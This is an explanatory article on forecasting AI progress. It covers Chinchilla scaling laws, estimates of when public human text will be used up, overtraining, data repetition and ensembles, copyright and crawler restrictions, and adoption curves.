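# Data limits on AI progress and AI's place on the adoption curve: how to forecast both

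## What data, compute and adoption mean in an AI forecast

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) estimates what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and how much they will have changed work, output and everyday decisions. Most current forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train on huge amounts of text using huge amounts of computing hardware. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about two questions. The first is whether a shortage of data will slow progress, since developers can keep buying computing power but people have written a limited amount of text. The second is whether AI has already reached most of the people and firms that will ever use it, or only a small share of them.

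### Tokens, parameters and training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb that one token is about 0.8 of an English word. A 100,000-word novel is therefore about 125,000 tokens. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which set the strength of the connections inside it.

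Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the true next token. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar and a broad knowledge of the world, though Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) that it does not yet fit any particular user's needs. Later stages adapt the model to those needs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards based on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.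 "Data" in a forecast therefore includes RL tasks and ways to grade them, as well as text.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, obtained the six by counting. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. That is four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens thus needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

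### The scaling law and the square-root rule

With a fixed compute budget, researchers can train a large model on less data or a small model on more. To choose between them, they fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. The error is measured as loss, the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.0 means that the true token typically got a probability of about 14%.

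The first such laws for language models implied that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best amount of data grows only as compute to the power of 0.27. A hundredfold increase in compute would then need about 3.5 times the data, so data would hardly be a constraint. Developers followed this advice, training both GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens.

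Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different answer. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The earlier experiments had used a single training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have looked with a schedule of the right length, and had leaned heavily on very small models. With both problems addressed, the team fitted this formula, now known by the name of the model they built to test it, Chinchilla:

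L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks as the model or the dataset grows, and A and B scale the penalties.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Taken at face value, its numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla model itself had used 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and they bring the formula back into line with about 20. Putting Gopher and Chinchilla through the corrected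 formula shows how the trade works:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same amount of compute to train. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss, but its additional training data lowers the loss by nearly twice as much. The overall difference in loss looks small, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

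The best split follows from the formula with a little calculus. Hold 6ND fixed, so that a model 1% larger must train on about 1% less data. That swap is worth making until the two effects on the loss cancel, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives an optimal model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and an optimal dataset that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. Under this square-root rule, 100 times the compute is best used with 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out, the two grow at the same rate only when the exponents are equal. The corrected values are close enough to equal, giving data an exponent of 0.49. In the original paper's projections, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP and 20.2 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model needs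 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP and 205.1 billion tokens.

If training data should grow with the square root of compute, a forecaster can convert a trend in compute into a trend in data. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The rule therefore implies that datasets should grow about 2.2 times a year, close to the 2.5 times the report gives. At about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, near the scale of the largest runs in the report, the 2022 projections put the data requirement at 21 trillion tokens. This demand helps explain why Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

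Actual demand for data can run well above the optimum, because the rule minimises the cost of training but not of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often overtrain, using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal and accepting a somewhat worse model than the same training budget could have produced. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 70B was overtrained by a factor of ten.

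The rule that optimal model size grows as the square root of compute is a sound default, but a data forecast that applies it far beyond the measured range could be off by a factor of three or four from this source alone. Two recent checks support the rule. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, refitted the law under three readings of them, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the square-root rule still holds on a newer set of training runs called Farseer. But *Skaling* (2026) also analyses Farseer and reports that the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, roughly as C^-0.11 to C^-0.15, so 100 times the compute needs only seven or eight times the data rather than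 ten. The gap widens with extrapolation. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the Farseer runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, or about 36 trillion tokens, while the rival estimates give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 8 to 12 trillion tokens.

Tokens are a somewhat inconsistent unit of data because their length depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the optimal ratio of data to parameters varies less when researchers measure text in bytes instead of tokens. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees, and gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains had matched the laws.

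### Three kinds of data shortage

In the formula, D counts tokens regardless of their content. That is a serious gap, because developers can be short of data in quite different ways. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the existing examples teach the right skill poorly. Better examples, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, would remedy this. A shortage of coverage means the skill or fact is missing from the data altogether. Forethought's example is financial modelling in Excel. A developer may have many finished spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building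 one.

More or better finished spreadsheets would not help there. The scaling law would not reveal the gap either, because it predicts the average loss over a large sample of text. A model can entirely lack a skill that takes up one token in a million with almost no effect on that average.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned the subject of each quiz question, and found that models were more accurate when the count was higher. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions competitively. Letting models look up relevant documents worked far better. The models it tested are now old, but this kind of unevenness has lasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models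 correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

The other remedy is more RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests RL on models whose pretraining data was exactly controlled. RL failed in contexts the model had seen almost nothing of, but generalised well when such contexts made up a little over 1% of its pretraining data, raising the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 60%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related result by Gandhi and colleagues, in which RL had stopped improving a model but worked after further pretraining on text rich in certain reasoning behaviours. RL seems to strengthen and combine skills that are at least faintly present. It is a weak way to supply missing skills, though a small amount of the right data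 may be enough for RL to work.

Some remedies conflict with each other. Filtering out bad text raises quality but leaves less text. It may also change how much text is needed, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The best filter also depends on the purpose. In the research that Schmidt and colleagues survey, selecting examples for relevance works best when the target task differs from the training data, while selecting for difficulty works best with a large budget. Anyone claiming that AI "is running out of data" therefore needs to specify which data and for which skill.

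### Adoption, and how it connects to capability

A capable model changes little until people use it. One important use is decision support, in which software gives a person predictions, options or advice to inform a decision. For example, a program might list likely diagnoses for a doctor, who then chooses the treatment. The term doesn't cover programs that prescribe treatment on their own.

The adoption rate is the share of a defined population that uses a technology within a defined period. The choice of population and period matters because the share of firms that have ever tried a chatbot can differ greatly from the share of employees who used one yesterday, and both appear in headlines as adoption. Economists also distinguish the extensive margin, which is how many people or firms use the technology, from the intensive margin, which is how much each uses it.

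Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then leveling off at a ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point. On the logistic curve, the simplest of several formulas for an S-curve, this point comes at half the ceiling. It is hard to tell the stage of adoption from a single figure, because the stage depends on the ceiling. If 20% of firms use AI, the fastest growth is still to come if the ceiling is 90%, but has already passed if the ceiling is 25%.

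Adoption forecasts depend partly on capability forecasts, because a better model can make more uses worth adopting and so raise the ceiling on adoption. A curve fitted to the uses of an older model may therefore level off far too low. Gains in capability take time to affect adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

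Adoption also affects compute and data. Use brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of compute, and it generates new data. Developers already use feedback from users to update their systems. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), expect more data from agents, models that take actions and observe the results, because each interaction leaves a record that can be used for training. This kind of data could help most with coverage, since it shows which tasks people bring to AI. But it comes from places that have already adopted AI, so an industry that holds back because models do its work badly also produces little of the data that would improve them. Developers also don't always get access to the data that use generates. Many firms regard their records as their main advantage over competitors, and according to Forethought, developers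 currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

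## Estimating when public text will be used up

Forecasters consider public human text used up when the largest training dataset is as large as the supply of usable text. The best-known estimates of when this will happen come from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who made one in 2022 and another, with a different method, in 2024. The 2024 estimate is about 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032. Readers can redo most of the calculation by hand, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

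### Counting the text on the web

The supply estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. The team inferred the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears in one of every 1,000 pages in a representative sample, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The team did this for 100 words, from common to rare, taking the frequencies from a large collection of cleaned web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

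An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 438 trillion tokens

The paper reports a median of 510 trillion and doesn't explain the difference. The likely cause is that the inputs are ranges, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. For example, suppose two quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 8. Both have a median of 2, and 2 × 2 is 4. But the nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 8, 8, 16, 16 and 64, and their median is 8. This happens when a range stretches proportionally further above its median than below it, as the range for the page count does. Its top is 4.8 times the median, while its bottom is the median divided by 2.5.

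The page count could easily be off by a factor of two, because the Google service that the team queried returns about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. The count may also miss many pages in languages other than English. English accounts for about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, but one estimate puts its share of the whole web at 20%. Correcting for this difference could multiply the total by up to 2.25.

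Common Crawl also gives a lower bound. Villalobos and colleagues count 75 billion unique addresses in it, or about 130 trillion tokens at the same page length. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a higher count of over 300 billion pages, probably because it includes repeat captures, but a similar amount of text, likely more than 100 trillion tokens.

The supply of public text barely grows. The size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year. Dead links may explain part of this, since 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also drop its least useful pages as better ones appear, or the method may miss growth outside Western countries.

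### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or machine-generated filler. The 2024 paper assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. The middle of that range, about a fifth, leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens.

The paper then makes an allowance for repetition, because a model can train on the same text several times and still learn from it. The next section gives the formula for how quickly the benefit fades. Here the allowance multiplies the stock by three to five, or about 3.9 in the middle:

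510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

In their summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues give a rounder figure of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 400 trillion tokens include the value of training on the same text more than once, and only about 100 trillion are distinct text. Forecasters should therefore compare the 400 trillion with the total number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. If a developer reports how much unique text it has collected, they should compare that figure with the 100 trillion.

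### Demand and the crossing date

The team averaged two projections of demand. One extends the historical trend, in which the largest datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude). The other applies the square-root rule to a projection of training compute. At the recent pace of growth in compute, datasets would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the two methods roughly agree.

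Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year from there, the time until they reach 400 trillion is

ln(400 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.4) = 3.28 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 3.75 years

which puts the crossing at the start of 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of 400 trillion tokens suits a model with 20 trillion parameters. The 6ND rule then gives 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, in line with the paper's figure of 5 × 10^28.

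The same formula shows how much each assumption matters:

| Assumption | Years from April 2024 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion tokens, demand growing 2.4 times a year | 3.75 | Early 2028 |
| Stock of 100 trillion | 2.2 | Mid-2026 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion | 4.8 | Early 2029 |
| Stock grows 5% a year | 4.0 | Spring 2028 |
| Demand grows 1.7 times a year | 6.2 | Mid-2030 |
| Demand grows 3.3 times a year | 2.8 | Early 2027 |

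A tenfold increase in the stock, from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval, delays the date by only 2.6 years. The growth rate of demand matters more, and Epoch AI's estimates of it differ. The 2022 version found that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. A 2024 analysis by Robi Rahman and David Owen, cited in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year. A forecaster with limited time should study the demand trend before refining the count of web pages.

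### How overtraining brings the date forward

The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, and overtraining uses up text faster. With training compute (6ND) fixed, raising tokens per parameter by a factor of k multiplies the data by √k and divides the model's size by √k.

Fivefold overtraining therefore takes 2.24 times the data. Demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, so this is about 11 months' growth and moves the crossing from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times the data and moves the crossing 2.6 years earlier, to 2025. Both dates match those in the paper. With overtraining, the text also runs out at a lower level of training compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, a 400-trillion-token dataset is enough to train a 4-trillion-parameter model, which takes about 10^28 FLOP.

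To find out how far developers might go, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's profit:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

Here I is the number of tokens customers buy, P is the price per token, 2N is the compute needed to produce each token, and 6ND is the compute needed for training, with price and compute expressed in the same units. Customers buy more when the model's loss is lower and less when the price is higher, and the developer has a fixed compute budget for training and serving combined. If demand responds only weakly to price, the best policy is to train on close to 20 tokens per parameter. If demand responds more strongly to price, fivefold overtraining is worthwhile. If demand is very sensitive to both price and quality, the best policy reaches about 100-fold overtraining at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

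The paper assumes these sensitivities rather than measuring them, so 100-fold overtraining is a possibility to plan for, not a central forecast. The model also leaves out the cost of gathering data, which would probably rise as text became scarce and make overtraining less attractive.

It has also become harder to tell how overtrained a model is, because many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase. That is about 860 tokens per active parameter but only 30 per parameter overall. Against the classic figure of 20, the model is overtrained by a factor of 43 if only active parameters are counted, or 1.5 if all of them are. Microsoft AI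 puts the compute-optimal range for this design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which would make the factor between four and nine. The fivefold scenario therefore seems the more sensible default for models of this kind.

### Private text, images and video

The estimate leaves out text that search engines can't reach, sometimes called the deep web, most of which is on closed platforms such as Facebook. To estimate its size, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on one platform and divided by that platform's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write an average of one post and five comments a month, which adds up to roughly 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook gets 3.6% of web traffic, which implies a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives a total of 1,370 trillion using Twitter, 580 trillion using Instagram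 and 140 trillion using Reddit, which the team included as a check because its content is public. The geometric mean of the four totals is 760 trillion, but the highest is about twenty times the lowest, so the team expects the mean to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

Private messages hold at least as much. Meta's messaging apps processed 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the paper converts to 165 trillion tokens a year, or over 1,000 trillion in total. These figures look too low because the paper counts an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, while 0.8 words per token would give about 7. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of emails are unique.

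All this private text would delay the crossing by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Developers are unlikely to get most of it, because training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and rival companies hold the text on separate platforms. Social media posts are also probably much lower in quality than ordinary web pages.

Images and video must be converted into text tokens. By one estimate, an image carries at least as much information as three tokens, while image-processing models often use hundreds per image; the paper uses 30. People take a couple of trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photographs would be a few hundred trillion tokens.

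For video, the paper assumes that each second is worth one image. Users upload about 1 trillion seconds a year to YouTube, which has 7% of web traffic. Over ten years, these figures imply about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video, although the paper reports around 1,000 trillion. Counting each second as an image is generous, because the useful information in a video may be mostly speech, which carries at most four or five tokens a second. At five tokens a second, the total would be about 700 trillion.

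Astronomy and genomics produce far more data than any of these, about 10^18 tokens at face value. That data is highly repetitive and noisy, and it is unclear how much it would help a language model.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) contains the first version of the forecast. It divided text into low and high quality and used two projections of demand. Under both projections, the median date for using up high-quality text was in 2024. The medians were 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text, and 2046 and 2038 for images. Fortune (2024) later described this forecast as a 2026 cutoff for high-quality text, but 2026 was near the end of the forecast's range, not its central estimate.

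The team counted the books, scientific papers and computer code available in digital form. They assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset and that filtered web pages and other sources supply the rest. From this, they estimated a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets did pass 11 trillion tokens roughly on schedule, when Llama 3 used 15 trillion in spring 2024. Training didn't stall, because the definition of high-quality text had been too narrow. Research published in 2023 found that carefully filtered web text, which is much more abundant than curated collections, can outperform them. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this finding multiplied the estimated stock of high-quality data by five. Another finding that year, that models can train on the same data several times without much loss, multiplied it by a further two to five.

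Together these changes made the stock 10 to 25 times larger. Demand multiplies by 2.4 each year, so an increase of that size delays the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the move from 2024 to 2028. Better filtering or training methods could move the date again.

The 2022 team estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. It did not expect running out of high-quality text to halt progress.

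### Checking the forecast against newer datasets

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate of the stock since June 2024, but developers have since disclosed the sizes of many datasets. The table compares some of the largest with the projected growth of 2.4 times a year, starting from Llama 3. The figures up to February 2026 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models (models anyone can download) and their training data. Later figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Microsoft AI and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

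| Model | Date | Tokens disclosed | Projection for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 39 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 75 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 100 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | 100 trillion |
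| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 trillion | 144 trillion |

The projection was accurate until spring 2025. After that, the disclosed datasets stopped growing, and by mid-2026 the largest was about a third of the projected size. Other models from 2026 fit the same pattern. NVIDIA says it trained a model in its Nemotron 3.5 series on more than 20 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text on top of the 15.5 trillion its predecessor used.

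Developers' use of human text has grown even less than these totals suggest. K2-Horizon's training data includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (model-generated) text. MAI-Thinking-1 gives a clearer measure of human text use because Microsoft AI used no synthetic data in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated pages from what it collected. Its 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text equal about 30% of the estimated 100 trillion distinct usable tokens. Close comparisons also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens but estimates that other tokenizers would have counted more than 15 trillion.

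A shortage of compute explains the flat trend at least as well as a shortage of text does. Between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, active parameters rose from 37 billion to 49 billion and training tokens from 14.8 trillion to 33 trillion. By the 6ND rule, using active parameters, compute tripled while data grew 2.2 times, more than the square-root rule would suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, and a compute-optimal run on 100 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10^27, so at that scale DeepSeek had no use for 100 trillion tokens, whether or not the text was available.

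The companies with the most compute rarely disclose their token counts, but the count can be estimated roughly for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. Training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to the model card. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, and the run could have covered about 100 trillion tokens. The true number would be lower if the chips ran less efficiently or if much of the time went to reinforcement learning. Some of the tokens were probably repeats or synthetic text. Even half that total would exceed every dataset in the table.

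These two kinds of evidence lead to quite different dates. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they reach 400 trillion in spring 2029. At 1.7 times a year, roughly DeepSeek's recent rate, they reach it in early 2031. If they instead grow 2.4 times a year from 100 trillion in August 2025, they reach it in early 2027. The original range of 2026 to 2032 still seems reasonable, and there is too little public information to narrow it much.

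### Text that developers may not use

The stock estimate counts text that exists, whether or not its owners allow AI developers to use it. Many websites now object to this use, either in their terms of service or in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not visit. Longpre and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), audited 14,000 web domains used in common training datasets. In C4, a large collection of cleaned text from Common Crawl, they found that robots.txt files had fully restricted about 5% of all tokens within one year. Among the most actively maintained and important sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of the collection.

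Hosting companies have made blocking easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Its system refuses a crawler's requests, whereas a robots.txt file works only if the crawler obeys it.

Restrictions like these change the date less than their size suggests. If developers lose a fraction f of the stock, the crossing comes ln(1/(1 − f)) ÷ ln(2.4) years earlier. Losing 5% brings it forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% by about eight months. The restrictions do more harm to quality and coverage, because the sites that block crawlers tend to be well maintained, and news publishers are prominent among them. They also apply mainly to new text, since archives such as Common Crawl still hold copies of older pages. A model trained on plenty of text could therefore still lack information about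 recent events.

Copyright law could remove more text. In the United States, this depends mainly on whether training counts as fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. The first major rulings came in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In February a federal judge in Delaware rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In June two judges in California ruled at least partly for AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he wrote that such training would be illegal in many other cases. In November a court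 in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised.

Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. At that price and 125,000 tokens a book, a trillion tokens would cost about $24 billion. But Alsup's ruling allows a developer to buy and scan one copy of each book, which is far cheaper. Books are also a small part of the stock. In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all digitised books contain 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, so even a complete ban on training on books would remove at most about 2% of the 100 trillion distinct usable tokens.

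A general requirement for permission would shrink the usable stock far more. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes how the Pile, an influential open dataset, went offline after criticism that it included pirated books. Its replacement, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. It holds 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each. That is enough to train a compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The full stock would support about 40,000 times as much compute. Developers limited to such text would already have run out, and would depend on repeated data, synthetic data and licensed text to go further.

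## Working out how far compute can stretch a fixed dataset

A developer that has run out of new text can still use more compute by training on the same text again, training a larger model, or training several models and averaging their predictions. Each method lowers the loss, but only up to a limit. The estimated stock of 400 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition.

### What repeated text is worth

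An epoch is one full pass over the training dataset. Until 2023 most large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much additional epochs improve a model. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs.

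The team assumed that each repetition of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, because the model has already learned part of what the text contains. Adding up the repetitions gives approximately

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first epoch. D' is the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have lowered the loss by as much. It takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R* sets how slowly the value of repetition fades, and the team's fit put it at 15.4. Four epochs mean three repeats, so

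D'/U = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7

| Epochs | Worth in epochs of fresh data | Worth of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Direct comparisons support the figure for four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. Across 19 language tasks, the team found no significant difference between models trained for one epoch and for four. The multiplier of 3.9 in the stock estimate corresponds to just over four epochs, which is within the best-tested part of the curve.

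These results apply when the whole dataset repeats. Muennighoff and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

The lower rows of the table are much less reliable. After many epochs the loss can rise instead of leveling off, and it did rise in runs of 44 epochs. The formula cannot represent a rise, and the team left most such runs out of the fit. The constant R* also depends on how the models were trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to three sets of runs and got R* values of 7.8, 14.0 and 23.8. Across these values, the ceiling on effective data ranges from about 9 to 25 times the dataset, while the effective data from four epochs ranges only from 3.5 to 3.8 times the dataset.

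### Weight decay and the loss floor

The loss rises because of overfitting. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise details that don't help it predict new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with fixed data and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,600 novels. With the usual training settings, adding epochs and parameters lowered the loss to 3.75 at best. Beyond that point more compute raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

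Kim and colleagues' first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training data repeatedly counteracts this shrinkage. Patterns that recur across many texts do this more than the details of a single text, so weight decay discourages memorising. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much.

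After the team had tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together, larger models were always better. The loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The best models trained for 8 to 16 epochs. At 1.4 billion parameters the second term is already down to about 0.04, so an infinitely large model would be only slightly better. The remaining 3.43 is a loss floor, the lowest loss that this training recipe can reach on this dataset.

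With the same data and recipe, a developer that has reached a loss of 3.47 could multiply its compute by a million and still not get below 3.43. To go lower, it needs more data or a better recipe.

### Ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues lowered the floor by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models train on the same text, but each starts from different random parameters and processes the text in a different order. The team points to a theory that each model learns only some of the useful features in the data, and often different features from the others.

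An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each got below the 3.43 floor for a single model of any size. With ever more models, the predicted floor was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when the team tuned the settings for large ensembles by using more epochs and less weight decay. Each model then overfits more, but averaging seems to make up for it. If the models also become ever larger, the predicted floor is 3.17.

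The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that last figure. This 5.17-fold data saving is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold saving. Stronger weight decay alone gave a 2.09-fold saving in a trained model and a 2.29-fold saving at the predicted floor.

More text would still help far more. When the team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the results implied that the loss would approach about 1.9 with unlimited data. The usual recipe's loss of 3.75 is 1.85 above that level. The best recipe with unlimited compute would lower the loss to 3.17, closing about a third of the gap.

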